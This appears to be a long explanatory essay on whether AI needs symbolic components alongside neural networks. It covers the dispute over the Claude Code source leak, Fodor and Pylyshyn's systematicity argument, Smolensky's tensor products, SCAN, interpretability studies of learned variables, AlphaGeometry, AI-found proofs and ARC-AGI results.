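The second commenter is right about at least one leader. According to Marcus, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a G7 audience in 2018 that combining networks with symbols was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that a code interpreter is a program inside the system. But Hinton was objecting to programs that people write, and o3 writes the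 programs its interpreter runs.

Marcus also says that the companies were building in the ability to run code "rather than learning it". This is only partly right, because OpenAI supplied the interpreter but trained o3 to use it.

The improvement with tools is good evidence that symbolic programs are useful, and it supports the claims about cost and reliability for these tasks. It is much weaker evidence about whether a network could do them alone. Marcus calls hybrids "likely to be necessary but not sufficient" and doubts that attaching a code interpreter to a language model will lead to human-level AI.

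### The dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a language model to read, write and run software. Its source code leaked on 31 March 2026. Anthropic had accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

Soon afterwards Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, said that the leak proved him right. He wrote that Claude Code had at its centre "a 3,167 line kernel called print.ts", which did pattern matching in the style of classical symbolic AI. The kernel was largely one IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

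Engineers who read the code describe print.ts differently. alex000kim (2026), an engineer who uses Claude Code daily, reports that the file has 5,594 lines, including a single function of 3,167 lines, which he lists among the code's "rough spots". *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a scathing essay on Anthropic's engineering, cites one reader who found that the function runs the agent, handles interruptions and rate limits, logs in to Amazon's cloud service, loads plugins and switches models. The reader thought it should be eight to ten separate modules.

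These are routine tasks in a large program, and none of them is a kernel for matching patterns. The pattern matcher that attracted the most attention is a rule in a different file that detects frustration by looking for swear words in users' messages. Marcus may have conflated the two, since the essay gives the same three figures for the function and discusses the swear words soon after.

The central loop is in a third file, query.ts. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) describes this 1,729-line loop as the heart of the system. It sends the conversation to the model, runs any tools the model calls, adds the results to the conversation and starts again. It normally stops when the model calls no more tools. 0xlumos reports in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* that Claude Code uses this loop for both interactive and unattended sessions. Anthropic's documentation lists "--print" as the option for running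 unattended, so print.ts probably manages that mode and runs the loop in query.ts.

Still, Claude Code is a hybrid, because the model runs commands and programs whose output supplies part of the answer. Some of the fixed code also resembles classical symbolic AI. Before Claude Code runs a shell command, it parses the command into a tree and checks each part against explicit rules about what is allowed. But Anthropic left some jobs to the model that a classical programmer would have written as rules. For example, alex000kim found that the method for coordinating several agents "is a prompt, not code".

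On X, Marcus counted "500,000 lines of symbolic code" in Claude Code. That total includes code for drawing the display and for an unreleased virtual pet. If all of this counts, any large program attached to a neural network would be strong evidence for hybrids. Marcus admits in a footnote to his essay that the symbolic part is a mess.

His claim about why Claude Code works so well is harder to check. Engineers call everything in an agent except the model its harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, including Claude Code. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a harness of roughly 100 lines and a single tool, which runs shell commands. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger. The scores come from the systems'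 developers, who used different models at different times. Even so, they suggest that an agent can do well at this kind of task with very little hand-written code.

Mini-SWE-Agent still has symbolic tools, because the shell gives it access to a whole computer, so this doesn't show that the model could do without them. Harnesses may still matter too. Barbaste and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a program automatically improved a harness that began with only a shell. The gains came from better tools, long-term memory and the software between the model and its tools, and the improved harness also worked with other families of models. Marcus offers no comparison that would show how much of Claude Code's success comes from its symbolic code. That would require swapping models while keeping the harness the same, and then swapping harnesses while keeping the model the same.

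The comparison with a person and a calculator also fits Claude Code less well than it fits a model that occasionally calls Python. The test *kw-bench* (2026) found that harnesses built by AI companies did worse with other companies' models. For example, Claude Code turns PDF pages into images, which suits Claude's vision but can handicap another model, whereas a calculator works equally well for everyone. The programmer Armin Ronacher suspects that Anthropic now trains its models with Claude Code in mind. If a company develops a model and a harness to fit each other, it makes more sense to treat them as one system.

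### Too broad or too narrow

Whether a system counts as a hybrid depends on how much we ask of its symbolic part:

| The symbolic part must be | GPT-2 | Model running Python | Model calling a logic solver | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that uses discrete symbols | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program that works out some of the answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A general reasoning program | No | Only if it loads one | Yes | Yes |
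| Rules about the problem that a person wrote | No | No | No | Yes |

Under either of the two broader definitions, the claim that AI needs hybrids is nearly trivial. Anyone who builds a useful AI system will want to give it a computer to use, and opponents of hybrids can accept that without changing their minds. Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn, but he presumably didn't mean that a trained network can't run a Python program. Richard Sutton objected to hand-crafted parts.

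The narrower definitions make the claim interesting, but a successful system without the kind of symbolic part they require would count against it. Claude Code, which Marcus calls the biggest advance since the language model, may be such a system. The engineers' accounts mention no logic solver and no hand-written theory of the software it edits. The language model does the reasoning about that software.

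Marcus uses both kinds of definition. He counts running Python as enough when he claims vindication, but asks for much more when he explains why networks need symbols. Since 2001 he has argued that a mind needs operations on variables, structured representations that distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse", and separate records for individuals and kinds. A Python program can have all of these, but calling one doesn't give them to the network, and Marcus agrees that AI needs "far more integration than a mere bolt-on would provide". So the success of o3 and Claude Code does little to support his more ambitious claim.

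A falsifiable claim would have to name a task, a standard and the kind of help that is not allowed. For example, someone could predict that no network will multiply ten-digit numbers with fewer than one error in a million unless it can call a program.

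## The argument that neural networks cannot reason by rules

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a neural network is the wrong kind of theory of how people think. Their argument was about human minds rather than machines, and it doesn't depend on test results. Much of the later case against neural networks, including Marcus's, builds on their paper.

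### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Their argument starts from a property they called systematicity, which means that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They held that this can be explained only if thoughts have parts that people can rearrange, like the words of a sentence. They argued that a network's representations lack such parts unless the network merely implements a symbolic system. They concluded that the mind is either not a network or is one only in the sense that a computer is a collection of circuits.

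Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic by comparing native speakers with someone who has memorised a phrase book. That person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. Similarly, anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence saying that he and Mary went, and from one that names four people, can also infer it from one that names three. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals were systematic too. An animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle should also be able to learn the reverse. They granted that this was an empirical question but were "prepared to bet" on the answer.

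*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) recounts some critics' reply that people are less systematic than this. For example, people's knowledge of the world interferes when they judge whether an argument is logically valid, and the same happens in language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves mention idioms. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand "kicked the bucket". But none of these examples shows a person who understands only one of the two sentences about John. The premise seems safe for simple cases, though a theory that people always apply rules perfectly would predict that they are more systematic than they are.

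Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that systematicity requires thoughts with parts. If English sentences can have the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, then anyone who has mastered that form and the words can build both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John". If each sentence were a single unit, like an entry in the phrase book, nothing would explain why people who can produce one can also produce the other. As for other explanations, they wrote that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objects that having parts is not enough. Someone could write a symbolic program whose rules allow John only as the one who loves and the girl only as the one who is loved, and it would have parts and rules but no systematicity. So the symbolic side also needs an extra assumption about which rules the mind contains.

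The premise about networks drew the most criticism. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a node might stand for "John loves the girl", but the label is there only for the human reader. A network with that node need not also have one for "the girl loves John". A connectionist could choose to build only networks that have both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn said that this isn't enough, because one must also explain how nature produces only systematic minds. The only mechanism they knew of that could do this was a symbolic system. They accepted that a network could implement such a system, but said that the symbols would then explain the psychology, and the network would explain only how the symbols were implemented.

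*Systematicity redux* puts this as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing symbols, they aren't an alternative to symbols. This is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants to replace symbolic theories, but not for an engineer, who can use a network that implements a symbolic system.

Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations. More followed. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several and says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. The most influential attempt came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.

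### Smolensky's reply: binding words to roles

If a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. Smolensky's tensor product representations, published in 1990, solve this by also giving each role in the sentence a vector and binding each word, called a filler, to its role.

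Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1), and the object role is (1, −1). Multiplying each number in a word's vector by each number in a role's vector binds the word to the role and gives a two-by-two grid. The sum of these grids represents the sentence.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mary as object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **"John loves Mary"** (sum) | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
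| Mary as subject | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| John as object | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **"Mary loves John"** (sum) | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two sentences now have different grids. We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row by the subject role and adding. The top row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and the bottom row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. We then divide by 2, which is the subject role multiplied by itself in the same way, and get (1, 2), or John. The object role gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 6 and 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, and dividing these by 2 gives (3, 1), or Mary.

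Mary drops out of the first calculation because the two role vectors are at right angles. More generally, recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*). To include the verb, we would need a third role and role vectors with at least three numbers each.

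Fodor and Pylyshyn had already criticised the cruder idea of giving the network one unit for John as the one who acts and an unrelated unit for John as the one acted upon. A tensor product uses the same vector for John whether he acts or is acted upon, so a network that can represent one kind of sentence has what it needs to represent the other.

In a 1990 reply, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that a symbolic expression literally contains its parts, so its parts can affect what happens next. The grid for "John loves Mary" contains "John" only in the sense that a calculation can recover it. They also complained that Smolensky had shown how a network could be systematic, but not why minds have to be, which was the puzzle. Nobody then had a large trained network in which to look for such parts. Researchers have since looked, and their results bear on both complaints.

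### Marcus's copying network

In 1998, and again in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus gave a much simpler example of a rule that a network fails to learn. The network has to copy four-digit binary numbers, so 1010 should give 1010. The rule is y = x, where x is a variable that can take any value. The training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. People who see a few of these examples and then get 1111 will answer 1111, but the network outputs 1110.

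We can see why in the simplest network for the job, which has four inputs connected directly to four outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and training changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the input on that connection. In every training example the last input is 0, so the weights on its connections never change. If the weight from the last input to the last output starts at 0.1, it will still be 0.1 after a million examples. The other three weights into the last output shrink to 0, because the right answer there was always 0. When the input is 1111, the last output is therefore 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, which rounds to 0.

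The first three outputs have learned to copy their own inputs, but this doesn't help the fourth, which has separate weights. Adding a hidden layer doesn't solve the problem either, because training still only adjusts the weights into the fourth output to keep it off.

Some networks avoid this problem. If all four positions share one copying weight, the network learns from the first three digits that this weight should be 1, so it also copies the fourth digit correctly. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, share weights across positions this way. A network that receives the whole number as a single quantity also has only one weight to learn. A network can also have a mechanism that selects a position in the input and copies whatever is there.

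Marcus regards networks that share weights across positions as implementing operations on variables, not as alternatives to them. He is partly right, because sharing weights makes the network treat every position alike, which is part of what a variable does. But it doesn't make the network copy its input. The same design could equally learn to turn every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

The argument is correct about the plain networks it describes, as anyone can check by doing the arithmetic, but it was never a proof about all networks. Marcus has since summarised the book's case more modestly, saying that the failure of these early networks meant there was no guarantee that any system would learn to manipulate symbols.

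### Expressing a rule and learning it

With the right weights, Marcus's network would copy every number correctly. Each output needs a weight of 1 from its own input and 0 from the others. The network can express this rule but doesn't learn it from the even numbers, because other weights fit them equally well.

The same distinction applies to much more powerful networks. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to pass information between positions in a text. In *Attention is Turing-Complete* (2021), Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved that a transformer can carry out any computation if it writes out steps. They showed how it could imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules.

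At each step the transformer writes down the machine's current state, the symbol the machine has just written and the direction it moves along the tape. The next step depends on the symbol in the cell the machine has reached. Attention finds the last step at which the machine was on that cell and retrieves the symbol it wrote there. The rest of the network then looks up the table entry for that state and symbol, which gives the next step.

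This proof assumes unlimited numerical precision and unlimited steps. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed more realistic precision in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) and found that written steps still make a great difference. A transformer that answers without writing steps has a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. If widely believed conjectures are true, it therefore cannot do tasks as basic as checking whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one point to another. If the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial of the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

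These theorems refute the claim that no transformer could follow rules, but they show only that suitable weights exist. Training may find other weights that fit the same examples. For example, some setting of a transformer's weights would carry out A*, but training the maze network on A*'s written steps produced weights that failed on most empty grids. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already accepted in 1988 that simple units could make up a Turing machine, and so that networks could express rules. They objected that nothing about networks makes them systematic.

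### Learning to "jump twice"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They created SCAN, a set of about 21,000 simple commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. These networks read a command one word at a time.

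When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. In another test, they included "jump" in training only on its own, along with all the commands for the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The best network then got only 1.2% of the new commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", right. In the same test with "turn left", accuracy was about 90%, probably because the action of turning left also occurred in many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP had only ever occurred as a complete answer. The failure with "jump" resembles that of Marcus's copying network, which couldn't produce a 1 in a place where it had never produced one before.

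According to Griffiths and colleagues, later work found that new architectures alone didn't solve the problem, even when the training data was perfectly systematic. A different kind of training, called meta-learning, did help. In meta-learning, the network trains on a long series of small tasks rather than one. Each task has some study examples and some questions, and training adjusts the weights so that the network answers the questions correctly given the examples. Because the answers change from task to task, the weights have to store a way of working them out rather than the answers themselves.

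In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni taught 25 people a tiny invented language in which words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as repeating a circle three times. After 14 examples, people's answers matched the rules exactly 80.7% of the time. A transformer that had practised on many similar invented languages scored 82.4%. It also made similar mistakes, but the researchers had included imitations of people's typical mistakes in its training. The human scores suggest that people are not perfectly systematic when the material is new.

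Meta-learning also brought the error rate on the "jump" test below 1% when Lake and Baroni trained the network on tasks that kept changing what the words meant. But the network still failed completely when the right answer was longer than any in its training.

Language models have since overcome that limit too. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a model 14 examples and had it break each command into shorter ones, then solve those in order. It got more than 99% right on SCAN, including the long answers. The model wrote repeated actions in a Python-like shorthand, which an ordinary program expanded, so the network had a little symbolic help. SCAN no longer distinguishes networks from people, but it did show that the same kind of network can score 99.8% or 1.2% on the same language, depending on its training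 examples.

### Symbols inside language models

A correct answer doesn't reveal how a network reached it. Researchers can now look inside the network, change what they find, and see whether the answer changes.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama3-70B. They used a task made famous by Marcus, who in 1999, with his colleagues, played seven-month-old babies two minutes of invented three-syllable sentences in a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga"). The babies could then tell that pattern from another, such as ABB, in sentences made entirely of new syllables. Marcus took this as evidence that babies use variables. Yang and colleagues gave the model two examples of a pattern, made of random words or pieces of words, and then the start of a third. For example, the right answer after "cup tree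 cup, lamp fish lamp, door sky" is "door". The model was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues found that the model reached the answer in three stages. In the early layers, some attention heads (components that pass information from one position to another) match the third item of each example with the earlier item it repeats. Their output represents the item's role, A or B, instead of the word itself. In the middle layers, other heads use the roles in the examples to predict that the next role is A. Later heads then retrieve the word that has that role in the unfinished example, "door". When they copied the activity that represented a role from an ABB problem into an ABA problem, the model shifted towards the ABB answer.

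Nobody designed Llama3 to do this. To investigate where the mechanism comes from, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on the same two patterns. They then swapped the internal representation of one role for that of the other and measured the "flip rate", which is how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer.

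| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns (100 words) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

Networks trained with 200 examples never learned to solve new problems. Those trained with two patterns and 100 words did, but they relied on statistics about the words. When Li and Webb kept training these networks long after the networks had mastered the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply.

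Architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, including weight sharing across positions in part of the network, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took roughly 40,000 training steps to learn the task instead of 20,000.

One of their tests resembles Marcus's odd-number test. During training, half the words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, and in the test the two halves swapped roles. With a vocabulary of 100 words the plain network did badly, but with 10,000 it was always right. This test is easier than Marcus's, because every word had been the correct answer to some training problem, whereas in his training examples the last digit was never 1. But in another experiment the flip rate fell to near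 zero when every word had a fixed role in training, so it isn't clear that the same mechanism explains the perfect scores.

The networks also reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. They identified roles the same way Llama3 does, but applied the rule by a different method.

McCoy and colleagues looked for Smolensky's tensor products in networks not designed to use them. They chose a set of roles, such as "subject noun" or "second letter in the list x", and fitted vectors for fillers and roles so that the resulting tensor products matched the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Then they replaced the originals with the tensor products. Their most thorough test used GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With its representations of the input replaced throughout, the model was nearly as accurate as before. The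 largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

They could also edit one part of a representation and leave the rest alone. In −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the one for 8, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. In another case they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and the model continued as if the sentence had been written that way. Across 31 kinds of edit, the answer changed as intended 90% of the time. This largely answers Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that such parts can't do anything, because it shows that a part can determine the model's output even if it exists only in the sense that a calculation can recover it.

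McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model had simply memorised a separate vector for each word in each role, the arrangement that Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised. They left some combinations out when they fitted their vectors, such as any list with C in third place. If the network stored each combination separately, the fitted vectors would not help predict the missing ones. But the vectors predicted the missing combinations well above chance in almost every network, though not for GPT-OSS in arithmetic.

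A good fit doesn't show how a network produces its representations, and the researchers had to guess the roles in advance. The tasks were also short and followed fixed templates. But two groups using different methods have found something like variables in language models, which makes it hard to argue that these models learn only surface statistics.

### Who is right if networks learn their own symbols?

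McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions. Eliminativists think the success of networks lets us drop symbols from theories of the mind. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can behave like a symbolic system only if it implements one. Smolensky's position, limitivism, is that networks approach symbolic systems but never fully become them.

McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism. Their edits worked 90% of the time, but should have worked every time if GPT-OSS were an exact symbolic system and their analysis were right. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS produces at the full stop. It succeeded 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the tensor products that imitated them. The model's vectors seem to contain the symbolic structure plus some deviation from it. The deviation may be noise,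 or it may help the model with the parts of language that don't follow neat rules.

Griffiths, McCoy, Webb and colleagues argue that neural networks can now do most of what once counted as evidence that people think with symbols, so these abilities can no longer show that people do. They suggest that symbols may still describe the problem that minds solve, while something more like a network describes how minds solve it. They add that these networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which they regard as products of symbolic systems.

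Marcus counts learned symbol manipulation as support for his own view. In 2022 he wrote that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", though a network without a separate symbolic system isn't a hybrid in the usual sense. In the same essay he divided systems into those that have symbol manipulation from the start, those that can learn it, and those that can't, and he put the deep learning systems of the time in the last group. Transformers can now learn symbol manipulation, at least for simple patterns like ABA.

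On these tasks, nobody had to build the symbols in, as one side predicted, but the successful networks did turn out to have roles and variables inside them, as the other side predicted. The claim that networks can't acquire such structure at all has fared worst. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that makes minds systematic, and Li and Webb's results suggest that one such mechanism is that a general rule is easier to learn than a long list of special cases when the data is varied enough.

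This mechanism probably doesn't explain how people reason by rules, because people learn from far less data. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Networks trained on only as much language as a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Marcus has long argued that a little built-in symbol manipulation would make learning more efficient, and the evidence from language models doesn't count against that.

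## How systems perform with and without a symbolic part

Even if language models learn something like variables, a separate symbolic system may still help them. One way to measure how much is to test the parts of a hybrid system separately and count the problems each can solve. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

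### AlphaGeometry with parts removed

AlphaGeometry consists of a deduction engine and a language model. The engine applies rules of geometry and algebra to the given facts until it can derive nothing new. Many proofs also need a point that is not in the original diagram, and the engine can't add one. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), whenever the engine's deductions don't include the conclusion, the language model proposes a new point, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram.

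Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The model might propose D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then derive that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal.

Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, had no large collection of human proofs to train the model on, so they made their own. A program generated random diagrams, the engine derived what it could from them, and the program traced each conclusion back to the steps it needed. They then tested several combinations on 30 Olympiad problems:

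| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine, with the trained language model (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

The symbolic engine solved 14 problems alone, and adding the trained model raised the total to 25. An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9, according to The Decoder. Hand-written rules could account for only four of the 11 added problems. The hybrid was therefore clearly better than its symbolic part alone. GPT-4 solved none, but this is weaker evidence that a network needs an engine, because GPT-4 was a general model from 2023 with no special training in geometry.

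Symbolic methods could do better than the engine did alone. Later in 2024, Sinha and colleagues showed in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* that the engine solved 21 of the 30 problems when combined with an algebraic technique from the 1970s, taking at most five minutes per problem on a laptop. Adding the technique to AlphaGeometry's results brought the total to 27.

The next version, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84% of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original (The Decoder, *AlphaGeometry2*). DeepMind had improved both the engine and the language model, so the gain can't be credited to either alone. In an appendix to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), the researchers had a language model write whole proofs without the engine, some of them partly correct. The researchers thought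 that language models might eventually manage without such tools, but that the tools would remain essential until the models became faster and stopped making things up.

### The Olympiad in ordinary language

DeepMind entered AlphaGeometry2 and AlphaProof in the 2024 Olympiad. In AlphaProof, a language model proposes proof steps in Lean, and Lean checks them. Belle and Marcus count both systems as hybrids. Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

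A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session. Neither used a proof checker. Another company, Harmonic, also solved five with Aristotle, a system that writes its proofs in Lean and has a separate geometry engine.

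By the summer of 2025, systems with and without a symbolic part had solved the same number of problems. In 2024 one could still have argued that only hybrids came close to a gold medal. These results show that a network can reason at this level without a symbolic engine, though they aren't a controlled comparison because the problems change every year.

Aristotle's proofs had the advantage that nobody had to look for gaps in the reasoning once Lean had accepted them. Experienced mathematicians had to grade the English proofs line by line.

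### The proofs of 2026

This difference became more important in 2026, when AI began to solve problems that no human had solved. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer has checked it.

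How much of the idea came from the agents is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent a year on the problem with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to *anaguma's Shortform*, an ongoing thread started in 2024 on the forum LessWrong. In November they released a computer-checkable proof that needs no outside force, also made with heavy use of AI.

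In December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. An unreleased model found a counterexample, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the counterexample, and a formal version then passed proof checkers, as the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month.

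In both cases language models found the argument, with or without human ideas to start from, and a symbolic program checked it. OpenAI's agents may also have used symbolic programs, such as code or a proof checker, to help with the search during those 88 hours. But neither result came from a deduction engine like AlphaGeometry's, with hand-written rules about fluids or operators.

The checkers matter more for long proofs than for short ones. The invariant subspace paper is five pages long, so specialists could have checked it without Lean. The first Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis proof, by Claude and Alpöge, had 17.4 million lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Nobody could have read the long version, and even the short one would take a person months. The reason to use a symbolic part for proofs this long is that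 it lets people trust the result, rather than that it helps the system find the proof.

### AlexNot and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, require the solver to work out a new rule each time, unlike mathematics, where people wrote down the formal rules long ago. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to infer the change and apply it to another grid. Since no two puzzles share a rule, a programmer can't write the rules in advance, and a few examples are far too little data for ordinary network training. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, usually combine two or more rules.

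AlexNot, the system described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, contains no neural network. Case and Danger built it to see how far symbolic methods could get alone. It compresses the examples by searching for a short program that explains as much of them as possible. An evolutionary search makes variants of programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern matchers guide the search using basic ideas such as movement and counting.

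AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%) at $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They conclude that the combination is better than either part alone.

This is probably right, but the size of the gain is uncertain because sources disagree about which puzzles produced NVARC's own score of 24.03%. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the contest, lists it as a result on the private set. NVIDIA (2025), whose researchers built NVARC, calls it a public leaderboard score. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the live leaderboard uses a separate "semi-private" set, while the private set decides the final ranking. If the two sets are equally hard, AlexNot added 7.5 points, or nine puzzles out of 120. That is more than half the number AlexNot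 solved by itself on the public set, so it must have solved many puzzles that NVARC could not.

Both systems are now far behind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set and the winner reached 91.25%. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, slightly more than AlexNot and NVARC together.

At least one of the leading systems is a hybrid. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that write programs to transform the puzzle grids, test them on the examples and pass them to another agent for revision. The agents run on an open model, compressed to fit the contest's hardware, and scored 87.22% on the semi-private set used for the public leaderboard. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, reports that an earlier attempt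 to solve the puzzles by writing Python scored 1.67% on the same set. Both systems could use Python, so nearly all of the difference must come from the language model, its training and the way the agents work together. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

So running programs may well be useful here, but it was not the ingredient that had been missing.

### Games with unstated rules

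ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid and a set of legal moves but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of moves the player made with the number people needed on their first attempt.

At first, these games looked like strong evidence for explicit world models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and plan its moves by simulating them in the program. The score rose to 95.35%. They did not change the model's weights, but they gave games that went badly a second run at a higher setting and counted the better score.

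But their harness also kept a full record of each game. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.6, without a program of the rules, scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. Tripling 13.33% gives 40%, so memory alone might explain a third of the improvement that Zeng and colleagues reported.

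How an agent stores and retrieves its past moves might help explain its performance. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services for building AI agents, used a method that logs past moves and retrieves only the relevant ones. According to their blog, the research behind the method reached scores similar to those of the harness by Zeng and colleagues, with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than harnesses of that type. Other work on these games also leaves the source of an agent's performance unclear. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, admits that an earlier agent combined three ideas without showing which one was responsible for its performance.

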